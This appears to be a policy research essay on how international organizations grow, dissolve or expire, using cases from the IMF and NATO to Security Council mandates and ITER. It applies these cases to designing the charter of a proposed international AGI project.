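This standard is easy to meet when a treaty is vague, because an expansion that the text did not imply can still count as developing it if the text does not clearly rule it out. The judges defended their approach by arguing that an alliance has to adapt and that governments need freedom in foreign policy. They acknowledged the danger that a treaty's content could change gradually without a formal amendment, but thought that the Bundestag had other means of control. It votes on the defence budget and on new alliance members. Since a 1994 ruling, it must also approve deployments of German troops abroad, in advance except in emergencies (German History in Documents and Images, *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr (July 12, 1994)*, 1994).

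Parliament's control over troops is substantial, because NATO has few forces of its own. But a government can put heavy pressure on its legislators. Six days before the judgment, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had tied a vote on sending troops to fight terrorism after the September 11 attacks to a confidence vote. Members of his coalition who opposed the deployment could vote against it only by voting to bring down their own government. Paulus (2002), in *Quo vadis Democratic Control*, counted that vote and the judgment as two severe blows to parliamentary control.

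The judges did hold that the government acts ultra vires towards its own parliament if it helps to develop NATO in a way that violates the treaty's essential structure, though breaking individual provisions is not enough. The German constitution also allows Germany to join such alliances only to preserve peace, so it could not take part in a NATO that had stopped serving peace or was preparing wars of aggression. The judges found no sign of this in the 1999 concept, largely because NATO promised in it that operations would comply with international law. That evidence was thin, since many lawyers thought that the bombing then under way did not comply.

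The limit came up again in 2007, when left-wing legislators objected to Germany's part in the expanded NATO mission in Afghanistan. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 July 2007* (2007), the Federal Constitutional Court again found no violation of the Bundestag's rights. If fighting in Afghanistan can count as preserving peace in the North Atlantic area, the limit excludes very little other than aggression.

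### Why one charter changed and the other did not

The IMF's members needed an amendment because the rule on par values was precise. A floating currency clearly did not have a fixed price, and no reading of the Articles could make floating legal. The members broke the rule anyway, but because it was precise, they had to admit that they had abandoned it and ask their legislatures for a new one. NATO's members could avoid amending their treaty because Article 5 requires them to respond to an attack but does not prohibit operations for other reasons.

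An amendment after the fact limits what legislators can decide. In 1976 they could not realistically restore fixed exchange rates by voting no, so they could only choose whether floating would be legal. Their vote still made the new rules public and settled whether the Fund was acting lawfully. Reinterpretation is quicker and may suit an alliance that has to respond to a war, but it leaves the decision to the governments that want the change.

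The training threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty resembles an IMF par value, because members could get past it only by openly ignoring or changing it. The word "beneficial" is more like NATO's aim of peace, since members could move from medical research to crowd control without changing the word.

### Growth that members approved

In most of the cases so far, a majority of the members, or of the votes, approved the expansion, although people often describe competence creep as if organizations expanded on their own. The important distinction is between growth approved in this way and growth in which staff or judges extend an organization's powers without the support of most members.

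| Change | Who approved it | Who objected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floating exchange rates and IMF surveillance | Members with at least four-fifths of the votes | Some directors and staff, about the vague wording |
| Structural conditions on IMF loans | The executive board, and borrowers that needed the money | Many people in borrowing countries |
| NATO operations without an attack on a member | All member governments | Some national legislators |
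| UN forces in Suez and the Congo | The General Assembly and the Security Council | France and the Soviet Union, among others |
| Naming users of chemical weapons | Over two-thirds of the OPCW members that voted | Russia and Iran, among others |
| World Bank work on criminal justice | The Bank's general counsel, after which the directors could still reject each project | Critics who saw a double standard |
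| Precedence of EU law over national law | The EU court | Several national constitutional courts, on some points |

Only the last case comes close to growth against the members' will. Even there, the governments later accepted the rule that the court had made without them, and in 2007 they attached a declaration to the Lisbon Treaty in which they recalled the court's case law. Their acceptance is weaker evidence of consent than it seems, because reversing the court would have required all of them to agree to a treaty change. Under such a requirement, a single member that favors a court's extension of an organization's powers can block its reversal.

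In two of the table's cases, peacekeeping and chemical weapons, the majority overrode a minority. A minority that agreed to majority voting when it joined can object that the majority had no power to decide the question, but not merely that it lost the vote. Ultra vires doctrine can address the objection about power.

There was probably more unwanted growth than the record shows. Members may stay silent to avoid a quarrel, as some did over Namibia, and staff usually shape the proposals that members vote on. But the staff in these cases never took over a new field while most members openly opposed it. They had good reason not to try, because the members funded the organization and could replace its leaders.

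### Why courts can do little about approved growth

Ultra vires doctrine protects members from an organization that exceeds the powers they gave it, so it does little to stop a change that they all want and could write into the charter. They may not even need to amend the charter, because the Vienna Convention requires interpreters of a treaty to take account of the parties' later agreements and of practice that shows their agreement. The members' approval of an act is therefore evidence that the charter allowed it.

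When members approve an organization's expansion, few parties are also left who can challenge it in court. After a unanimous decision, no member government has a reason to object. The PDS could bring its case only because German law lets a parliamentary group defend the Bundestag's rights against the government, and the judges could rule on Germany's participation but not on NATO itself. Non-members have even less recourse. The North Atlantic Treaty gave Yugoslavia no rights, so when it sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice in 1999, it did so over their use of force. The court dismissed every case for lack of jurisdiction.

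The nine proposed founders of a joint AGI body could likewise agree to let their police forces use its models in ways that the original negotiators would have rejected. A tribunal that heard complaints only from member governments would receive none, so the charter would have to give a say to someone other than those governments. It could require their legislatures to approve any new category of use, just as the German parliament can veto use of the EU's flexibility clause. Legislators could still give in to pressure from their governments, as Schröder's coalition did, but they would have to vote before the new use began.

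## How international organizations end

Many international organizations end, although political scientists long treated it as normal for them to outlive their original jobs, as the IMF and NATO did. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, counted 561 founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them (39%) had ended by 2015. How they ended matters to anyone drafting a charter, because an expiry date is only a serious threat if members are willing to let an organization end, and limits that lapse with the charter may not bind whatever replaces it.

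### Five ways to end

To be in the dataset, an organization needed at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out organizations created by other organizations, which ended more often than the rest in at least one earlier study. She also left out provisional tribunals, such as the one that tried Tadić. She sorted the endings into five routes.

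| Route | Number | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succession | 61 | A different organization formally takes over some or all of the functions | International Refugee Organization, 1952 |
| Dissolution | 58 | The members agree to end it | Warsaw Pact, 1991 |
| Desuetude | 48 | It shows no activity for more than ten years, and nobody formally ends it | Conference of Independent African States, after 1963 |
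| Merger or absorption | 40 | It joins another organization | Two European space organizations that became ESA in 1975 |
| Expiry | 4 | Its founding treaty runs out | European Coal and Steel Community, 2002 |

These numbers add up to 211. The study's chart lists six more organizations whose route is unknown, which leaves one of the 218 unaccounted for.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts four expiries in two centuries, but this does not show that end dates rarely work, because she does not report how many charters had one. The count also leaves out temporary organizations that closed by another route. For example, the founders of the International Refugee Organization meant it to be temporary, but she describes its end as a succession.

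### Which organizations last

The organizations that ended had lasted an average of 23 years, and about half ended within two decades. These figures leave out the survivors, so they make a typical organization's life look shorter than it is. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, included survivors in a sample of 150 organizations and estimated a median life of about 65 years. Both studies found that the risk of ending is highest in the first few decades.

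International organizations tend to end around wars and other upheavals. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 25% of existing organizations ended in the 1930s and 29% in the 1940s, but only 5% in the 1980s. The share rose to 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. In Africa, the peak came with decolonization in the 1950s and 1960s. Of the 47 organizations that existed when the First World War began, she counts 16 as probable casualties. They included nine of the 12 European organizations, but only four of the 25 with global membership.

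She also used a statistical model to compare different kinds of organization by their risk of ending. European organizations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones, though much of that gap came from successions and mergers. When she counted only expiry, dissolution and desuetude, the differences between regions were no longer statistically significant. Technical and scientific organizations had about 40% less risk of ending than economic ones. Security organizations were more likely than economic ones to end without a successor. Organizations with more members lasted longer, but this may be partly because successful organizations attract members.

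Debre and Dijkstra's clearest result is that organizations with more than 50 employees were less likely to end without a successor. Their estimates imply that these organizations had between a tenth and a quarter of the risk that smaller ones had. They suggest that a large staff can find new tasks, broker compromises and lobby for money. But governments may also pay for more staff in organizations they already value. The method may also exaggerate the effect, because staff numbers were missing mostly for organizations that had ended, and Debre and Dijkstra classed an organization with missing numbers as small unless the literature indicated a sizeable staff.

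Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, found a similar pattern in a database of 534 organizations. They called an organization major if it had at least 50 staff, included at least half of the world's states, or had strong powers such as binding dispute settlement. About 10% of major organizations had ended without a replacement, compared with 33% of the others. Only one of the 49 organizations with at least 300 staff had ended this way.

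A joint AGI body would have some traits that favor closure and others that favor survival. It would have only nine founding members and its work would matter greatly to national security, but it would also be a technical organization with a large staff. On this evidence, the staff would probably make it hard to close.

### Does a narrow mandate shorten an organization's life?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that organizations with several broad functions survive better than those with one narrow purpose. Her explanation is plausible. An association of tin producers has little else to do when demand for tin falls, while the UN can turn to other problems. If she is right, drafters who narrow a mandate to keep an organization under control also make it more fragile. Members and staff who want to save it then have a reason to stretch the mandate.

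Her figures support this conclusion only weakly. General-purpose organizations, such as the European Union, had a lower risk of ending than economic ones, but the difference was only marginally significant, and it was not significant once she excluded successions and mergers. She also measured how many issues each organization covered and found no sign that narrow organizations ended sooner. Some of the oldest surviving organizations, such as the International Telecommunication Union (1865) and the Universal Postal Union (1874), do one narrow job.

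Debre and Dijkstra also found that organizations with a single task were more likely to end, but the result was statistically significant in only one of their seven models. Organizations with vaguely worded mandates seemed to last longer, though this result fell just short of significance. Sunset clauses and amendment procedures, which they coded together as a single yes-or-no item, had no clear effect.

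An organization with a narrow mandate can last as long as people keep needing the one thing it does. The Universal Postal Union has lasted because people still send letters and parcels abroad. A body whose only task was to build AGI would lose its purpose when it succeeded, and its staff and members would then have a strong reason to look for more work for it.

### What happens to the work

When an international organization ends, other organizations usually continue its work. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) traces what happened after 26 major organizations ended. It examines whether another institution took over each organization's functions, structure and legal position, and whether it received property, staff or all of the assets. Nine organizations had a full replacement, twelve had a partial one, and five ended without passing anything on.

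The League of Nations, created after the First World War to prevent another, was partly replaced by the United Nations. By 1945 the League had failed, and the two strongest victors of the Second World War had reasons to want a new organization. The United States had never joined the League, and the League had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for invading Finland. The UN Charter does not mention the League, but the UN took over its headquarters in Geneva and about 200 of its officials. According to Dijkstra and colleagues, one database codes the League as replaced, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's codes it as dead, although her own article gives it as an example of succession. The two databases disagree on about a fifth of all the organizations that ended.

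The International Refugee Organization, which had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949, resettled or sheltered refugees in Europe after the Second World War. The United States paid more than half of its budget and wanted to close it. By 1952 its remaining responsibilities had gone mainly to the countries where the refugees lived. Its case files went to the new UN High Commissioner for Refugees, whose budget was only $300,000. The first commissioner insisted that his office was not a successor, because it did not run camps or charter ships. But many refugees still needed help, so the office soon began its own operations and grew into a large agency despite American opposition.

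The Warsaw Pact had no successor. Its members renewed the treaty in 1985 for another twenty years, but they ended it in 1991 because the Soviet Union could no longer hold the alliance together and the other members no longer wanted to keep it. Dijkstra and colleagues note that organizations often disappeared completely when their dominant state was in decline.

A new organization works under its own charter, so its predecessor's limits do not bind it unless its founders copy them. States can therefore escape a rule they cannot amend by founding a successor. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that states may have replaced some organizations to get around members who blocked reform. When governments created the World Trade Organization in 1995, for example, the United States and the European Community withdrew from the trade agreement it replaced, so countries that refused the new rules would have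 lost their trading rights with the two largest markets.

If a few members of a joint AGI body blocked the removal of a ban on breaking into foreign computers, the rest could leave, found a second organization without the ban, and hire the same engineers. The original body's charter could make this harder by restricting who may receive its property, but it could not stop the engineers from changing jobs.

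### Organizations that exist in name only

Some organizations continue to exist but do little. The political scientist Julia Gray calls them "zombies". Dijkstra and Debre report her finding that only about half of international economic organizations were functioning, and that the rest were either dead or zombies.

It can be hard to tell whether an organization is dead or just inactive. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of five North African states, stopped meeting in 1994 after Libya refused to take over its presidency. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, citing Gray, says that it resumed its activities in 2012. Dijkstra and Debre count it as dead because its members had not held a plenary meeting since 2007, although its secretariat was still open.

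An inactive trade organization does little harm. But if the board of a joint AGI body stopped meeting because its members had quarrelled, the laboratory could still have staff, money and running computers, with nobody supervising it. The charter could guard against this by requiring the laboratory to stop work if the board fails to meet for a set period.

### When members leave

Organizations often survive the departure of important members. The United States was paying a quarter of the International Labour Organization's budget when it left in 1977. The organization cut its spending, and the United States returned in 1980. The United States stopped funding UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 2011, and the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018. Debre and Dijkstra credit staff with helping to keep both agencies running, at the refugee agency by persuading other governments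 to pay more.

Dijkstra and Debre attribute only one of 21 endings of major organizations to the withdrawal of a key state, that of an African coffee organization that became a private company. This figure probably understates the effect of withdrawals, because they generally listed one main cause for each ending. They attribute the League of Nations' end to a wish for a more ambitious organization after the Second World War, but Japan, Germany and Italy had left in the 1930s, which made the League much less useful. Britain announced that it would leave the Western European Union, a defence organization, shortly before the other members closed it in 2011. By then the European Union had already taken over its main functions.

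In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of which belonged to the UN system. It is too early to know how many will survive. Researchers usually wait for ten years of inactivity before they count an organization as dead, and many of the UN bodies on the list would not be in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data because other organizations created them. An organization can also lose money, staff and influence long before researchers count it as dead.

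An organization does not legally end just because members leave. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty stays in force even if it has fewer parties than it needed to take effect, unless it provides otherwise. Some charters do provide otherwise, such as CERN's convention, which ends the organization if it has fewer than five members.

A joint AGI body would be more vulnerable to the departure of a single member than most of these organizations. Other governments could make up for lost American money at UNESCO, but they could hardly replace American companies and data centres in a project that relied on them. The threat of withdrawal would therefore give the United States far more influence than its votes alone would.

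### Who closes an organization and who gets what

The League of Nations' founding treaty had no rule on dissolution, but a treaty's members can always end it by unanimous agreement. The League's Assembly voted to close it in April 1946. After that, the League existed only to settle its affairs, which a liquidation board finished doing in July 1947. Other charters make closure easier. The World Bank's, for example, lets a majority of the governors permanently stop new lending if they hold a majority of the votes.

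When an international organization closes, its creditors are normally paid before its members. The World Bank's charter forbids the Bank to distribute assets to members until it has paid its creditors or set money aside for them. Creditors have more difficulty when the organization has run out of money, as the International Tin Council did in October 1985. The Council, which bought tin to support its price, defaulted on its debts, and its creditors sued the member governments. In 1989 the House of Lords ruled that the members were not liable because the Council was a separate legal person. The members later agreed to pay a settlement well below what the creditors had claimed. People harmed by a joint AGI body could face the same problem if it closed before paying them, so its charter would need to make the members liable or require an insurance fund.

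Successors to a dissolved organization tend to take what is useful and leave the costs behind. In 1946 the members of the International Institute of Agriculture, a research body in Rome, agreed that the institute would pay its debts, dismiss its employees, and give its library, archives and remaining assets to the UN's new food agency. UNESCO accepted the archives of a defunct computing organization but refused to take its staff. The European Union took over the Western European Union's satellite centre and research institute but took on only three officials from its secretariat. The Western European Union's members had to arrange pensions, a redundancy plan and the storage of classified documents before they could close it.

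Under CERN's convention, the host state is responsible for liquidating the organization unless the members agree otherwise. Any surplus goes to the remaining members in proportion to what they have paid. This works for a physics laboratory because members can sell the equipment and share the money. In a joint AGI body, the same rule would put the host government in charge of the laboratory just as the other members lost their votes. Dividing the assets also wouldn't settle who controlled the AI, since anyone who kept a copy of the model weights could go on using it.

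## Charters with an expiry date

The European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) is one of the few international organizations that ended because its treaty ran out. Six countries founded it to place their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly to make it harder for France and Germany to prepare for another war. The treaty took effect on 23 July 1952 and expired exactly fifty years later. Pescatore (2002), in *The ECSC Treaty, origin and model of European unification*, recalls that people at first saw fifty years as almost an eternity.

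By then, little of the ECSC was left to close. Its executive and council had merged with those of the two newer European Communities in 1967, when all three already shared a court and a parliament. According to CVCE's *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty*, the only body the ECSC still had to itself was a consultative committee, which stopped work in June 2002 and left its tasks to a similar EU committee. The ECSC's assets and debts passed to the European Community the day after the treaty expired. Agence Europe's *Commission ready for post-ECSC* (2002) put their net value at €1.6 billion, which governments set aside for coal and steel research.

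The expiry did end some special rules. The treaty had banned most state aid for rescuing steel companies. After it expired, the European Commission proposed to treat steel like any other industry, according to CORDIS News' *State aid to steel R&D subject to new rules*. The treaty had also left trade policy on coal and steel to the member states, and Pescatore expected that power to pass to the Community. If he was right, the surviving institutions gained power when the treaty expired, because one of their limits expired with it.

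Companies were still liable for what they had done while the treaty was in force. In 2006 the Commission fined a steel company €10 million for taking part in a cartel that had ended in 1991. *The Court of Justice upholds the Commission's decisions fining ArcelorMittal Luxembourg* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2011) explains that the judges applied the expired treaty's ban on cartels, but based the Commission's power to impose the fine on the general European treaty. If a joint AGI body expired without a successor, there might be nobody with the power to penalize earlier violations, and members would have less reason to obey its charter in the last few months.

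### Intelsat's interim agreement

Intelsat's founders wanted satellites in orbit quickly, so in 1964 they signed an interim agreement and promised to negotiate a permanent one. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces the timetable. The governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements within a year of the global system starting to operate, and no later than 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and members were to aim for a permanent agreement in force by 1 January 1970.

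The committee delivered its report in December 1968. Forethought dates worldwide satellite coverage to 1969, so the calendar date apparently triggered the talks, not the achievement of that coverage. The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969, but the members did not agree on a text until May 1971, after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, more than three years after the target.

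The interim agreement did not lapse in the meantime, because Article XV kept it in effect until its replacement was ready. The United States had started with about 60% of the votes and could never fall below half, since the agreement limited the combined share of later members to 17%. An American company, COMSAT, managed the satellites. The United States could have kept these advantages by dragging out the talks, but it accepted a 40% cap on its vote, however much it used the system, and COMSAT gave up management by 1979.

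Forethought describes these concessions as the expected trade-off for a quick and favourable deal in 1964. The United States also needed its partners, because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and a satellite network is of little use in a country that won't allow a ground station. Any member could leave on three months' notice. The interim agreement had also already settled some of the later terms, including that every member would have a chance to help determine general policy.

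### From a fixed term to a permanent one

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons. It took effect in 1970 with an initial 25-year term, after which a conference had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 the members made it permanent. They also agreed to strengthen their regular reviews of the treaty, complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and work toward a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

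Negotiators finished the nuclear test ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. The countries without nuclear weapons had given up a date on which the nuclear powers needed their votes when they agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent.

National legislatures have faced the same choice with central banks. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States for twenty years in 1791 and let it lapse in 1811, after the House rejected renewal by one vote and the vice president broke a Senate tie by voting against it. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank in 1832, so its federal charter expired in 1836, though the bank continued under a Pennsylvania charter until it failed in 1841. The Federal Reserve's regional banks also began with twenty-year charters, but Congress removed the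 limit in 1927, about seven years before the charters would have expired. State banks competed with both earlier banks and could take over much of their business, whereas the Federal Reserve was much harder to replace by 1927.

### ITER's 35 years

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in France. Its founding agreement, available on EUR-Lex, has the strictest expiry clause of these examples. The agreement lasts 35 years, and ITER must spend the last five years, or fewer if France agrees, shutting down its facilities. The council may extend the agreement by at most ten years in total, and must decide to do so unanimously at least six years before it expires. An extension must not change the nature of ITER's work or the way members pay for it.

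The agreement took effect in October 2007 and expires in October 2042, so the five-year shutdown should begin in October 2037. But under the schedule that ITER (2024) announced, the reactor won't start running on deuterium and tritium, the fuel it was designed to use, until 2039. Without an extension or a shorter shutdown, ITER would have to start closing two years before its most important experiments. The members have until October 2036 to agree on an extension, and any one of the seven could refuse. Even a full extension would allow only about eight years of these experiments before the shutdown.

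A joint AGI body could copy the idea of reserving time and money for an orderly shutdown, which most charters leave out. An expiry date would be harder to copy. ITER's may come too soon because the project is late, while an AGI body's could come too late if AI improves faster than the founders expect.

### Conditions for ending limits on AI

A charter can also expire when a specified event occurs, either instead of or in addition to a fixed date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares ways of deciding when governments should relax a limit on AI development. It considers an agreement among NATO members and China to cap the computing power used to train a model, rather than a joint laboratory, but the drafters of a laboratory's charter would face a similar choice.

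Finke surveys treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None lists conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with members that want to leave early.

Some of Finke's dates are wrong. A member must give three months' notice, not six, before withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke also says Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 after a "24-year period", but the treaty's minimum term ran only until the end of 1936, and Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia on nuclear weapons, was two days from expiring, not a month, when its extension took effect in February 2021. None of these errors changes Finke's conclusions.

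Finke grades each condition on four criteria: how accurately it tracks whether the risks from AI are under control, how clearly everyone can verify that it has been met, how much freedom it leaves governments, and how well it has worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Preservation of sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
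| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparing for advanced AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later agreement sets the conditions | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

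No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. Anyone can verify that a date has passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is more relevant but much easier to dispute. The grades are Finke's own judgments, and at least one looks generous. Finke gives a lack of incidents under the limit a medium grade for accuracy, despite conceding that it would be only weak evidence that lifting the limit is safe.

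Another drawback of an expiry date is that people can prepare for it. Finke expects AI developers to use the last years of an agreement to get ready for larger training runs, and companies to lobby governments before the renewal decision. Japan's navy did something similar in 1934, when it began designing the battleship *Yamato*, which was far heavier than the naval treaty then in force allowed. Construction began in 1937.

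Finke proposes a term of five years, during which a new organization would work out conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because that was roughly the shortest time anyone had taken to build a data centre for frontier AI, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

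The proposal sensibly gives experts time to study a problem that nobody can yet define well. But its deadline puts pressure on the wrong governments. Those that most want to build AI have little reason to compromise, because they get what they want when an agreement restricting it expires.

A joint AGI body would lose power when its charter expired, which is a reason to include an expiry date. But if the whole draft treaty that Forethought published expired on one day, its limits on training outside the project would end at the same time as the body's powers. The founders could avoid this by putting the limits in a separate agreement with no expiry date.

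### Five years after AGI, or 2045

MacAskill's draft treaty requires members to make definitive arrangements no more than five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If the project built AGI in 2030, the deadline would be 2035. If it built AGI after 2040 or not at all, the deadline would be 2045.

The draft leaves it to an expert committee, "if necessary", to declare that AGI exists, but does not specify who appoints the experts or who decides that they are needed. Neither choice is on the draft's list of major decisions, so a simple majority of votes would be enough. With 52% of the equity, the United States could choose the experts alone, although it would have the most to lose from new terms. In the 2030 example, a committee that refused to recognize AGI could delay the deadline by ten years, but no longer, because of the fixed date.

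MacAskill's definition would give such a committee a lot of discretion. Read literally, "all economically useful tasks" includes physical work, so the committee could insist that AGI had not arrived because robots still cost more than human plumbers, even if the AI already outperformed every scientist on the project.

The founders could use an event that is easier to check, such as the first training run above a set size, but better algorithms would gradually make size a poor measure of ability. A better option might be to let any three founding members declare that AGI exists. They might do so too early, but this would do little harm because the members would only start negotiating sooner than necessary.

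The draft also has no equivalent of Intelsat's Article XV to settle what happens if the talks fail. Lawyers would probably conclude that the interim treaty stays in force, because a deadline for making a new agreement does not by itself end the old one. The United States would then keep its majority. If the treaty lapsed instead, half of the project's computing power would still be on American soil, and the other members would lose their votes. Either outcome would favor the United States over its partners, which would weaken their bargaining position. The nine founders could also avoid the deadline by amending the treaty, since an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes and they would hold 67% of the equity.

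The members would also have little time to negotiate. Intelsat's members took four years to get from their first conference to a permanent agreement in force. At that pace, the members of the AGI project would have to start talks within a year of building AGI. MacAskill also takes seriously the possibility of AI becoming vastly more efficient within a year of AGI, in which case an agreement five years after AGI might come too late to matter. And the United States would no longer have the reasons to compromise that it had in the 1970s, because a country with AGI in its own data centres would depend much less on its partners than a satellite network depends on foreign ground stations.

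The other founders would therefore do better to settle the most important terms before AGI exists. The charter could cap the American vote at 40% from the deadline onward unless members had agreed otherwise, so the United States would lose its majority if the talks failed. The United States might refuse to join on those terms, although in 1964 it accepted that a later agreement would probably reduce its control.

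## Renewal votes, default rules and the reverse veto

MacAskill's draft treaty has no default rule for what happens if members miss its deadline. Such a rule either ends the mandate or continues it, and that choice usually matters more than the date. In June 1999 the UN Security Council set up a mission in Kosovo for an initial 12 months, to continue unless the Council decided otherwise, and the mission is still there. The UN force in Lebanon needs a vote to stay past each expiry date. The Council renewed it dozens of times after 1978, but the force is about to leave because the United States would not agree to keep renewing it.

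The Security Council has 15 members. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. The Council therefore often fails to agree, which makes it a useful case for studying the effects of default rules.

### The sanctions on Iraq

In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq, with no end date. After Iraq's defeat, the Council promised to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once it agreed that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Any permanent member could block that agreement and so keep the sanctions in place.

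The American lawyer David Caron called this power the reverse veto in "The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council", a 1993 article in the *American Journal of International Law*. Whereas an ordinary veto blocks a new measure, a reverse veto stops the Council from ending one already in force, even if nearly every member has changed its mind. Caron suggested that the resolution creating a measure could set a different voting rule for ending it, so that one permanent member could not keep it in force alone.

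MERIP's *The Politics of Consensus in the Gulf* (2000) describes how most states at first considered the sanctions on Iraq an appropriate response. Their support weakened as the harm to Iraqi civilians became more visible, the weapons inspections began to look political, and American policy turned toward removing Saddam Hussein. France, Russia and China wanted to ease the sanctions, but President Clinton said in November 1997 that they would last until the end of time or as long as Saddam did. The UN Security Council lifted most of them in May 2003, after an American-led invasion overthrew him.

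From December 1996, the Council also let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, but it had to renew that programme about every six months. Without a new vote, the relief would therefore have lapsed while the sanctions continued.

A reverse veto has some advantages. If sanctions expire every year, the target can wait for the coalition to tire or try to win over one permanent member before the next vote. Some governments may also agree to a measure only if they can control when it ends. But members who expect a measure to be permanent have a reason to refuse it. From 2000, the Council put time limits on several new sanctions, starting with a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea.

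### Kosovo and Lebanon

Resolution 1244 created the UN mission in Kosovo, which governed the territory after NATO's bombing campaign. The mission had an initial term of 12 months and would then continue until the Security Council decided otherwise, according to KosovaPress' *Çka thotë 1244-shi, Rezoluta që solli NATO-n në Kosovë* (2026). No vote was needed when the first year ended in June 2000. Kosovo declared independence in 2008 and now governs itself, and its leaders have long asked the UN to close the mission.

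The United States agrees with them. In April 2026 its deputy ambassador, Tammy Bruce, pointed out that the mission no longer governed, kept order or mediated, according to Telegrafi's *SHBA kërkon mbylljen e UNMIK-ut në Kosovë*. She asked the countries that pay for it to reconsider. Sufaj's *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën* (2026) reported that the United States called for closure again in October, but Russia and China objected. Either country can keep the mission open by vetoing its closure.

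Critics can still try to shrink the UN mission in Kosovo. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, approves its budget each year. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *We continue to call on Kosovo and Serbia to resolve outstanding disagreements*, Britain called a strategic review of the mission "overdue" and said that a proposed budget cut of 8.6% must bring real savings.

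The same clause covers the NATO-led force in Kosovo, which the United States wants to keep. If that force had needed a new mandate every year, Russia could have ended its UN authorization at any renewal. The default therefore protects something each side values, which may help explain why neither has pressed to replace the whole resolution.

The UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) has the opposite default, because its mandate lapses unless the Council renews it. The Council created the force in March 1978 to confirm that Israeli troops had withdrawn from southern Lebanon. For decades the renewals were routine. In June 2025 Lebanon asked for another year and the UN Secretary-General recommended it, but the Trump administration wanted the force to close.

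The United States first demanded that the UN peacekeeping mission in Lebanon close within six months, then demanded a final one-year extension, according to Euronews' *ООН проголосовала за прекращение деятельности своих миротворческих сил в Ливане* (2025). France bargained for a 16-month extension, L'Orient Today's *UN Security Council renews Lebanon peacekeeping mission until end of 2026* (2025) reported. On 28 August 2025, three days before the mandate ran out, the Security Council voted unanimously to extend it "for a final time" until 31 December 2026.

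That unanimous vote overstated support for closing the force. Algeria voted for the resolution even though its ambassador called the force indispensable to stability in the region. A failed vote would have closed the force even sooner, so its supporters had to accept what the United States offered. Under the rule used for Kosovo, the United States would have needed their votes to close the force, and France could have vetoed the closure.

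The closing date also stayed in place after Hezbollah resumed its rocket attacks and Israel invaded Lebanon again in March 2026. In early November the force confirmed that it would start leaving at the end of the year, despite Lebanon's appeals for an extension (The Times of Israel, *UNIFIL confirms it will start leaving south Lebanon when mandate ends*, 2026). By 20 November the Council had announced no replacement, although France was drafting a resolution on what should come next, according to Arab News' *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*.

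### Snapback on Iran

Resolution 2231 of July 2015 endorsed a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. If Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could veto a resolution to restore the sanctions. The negotiators therefore arranged for the Council to vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. If no such resolution passed, the sanctions would return by default.

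Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a party could notify the UN Security Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, or the old sanctions would return. Britain and France could each veto that resolution, so either could restore the sanctions alone. This procedure, known as snapback, was due to expire on 18 October 2025 with most of Resolution 2231, which had established it.

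The United States tried to use the snapback mechanism to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after it had left the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members opposed the attempt, mostly because they no longer considered the United States a party to the deal, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

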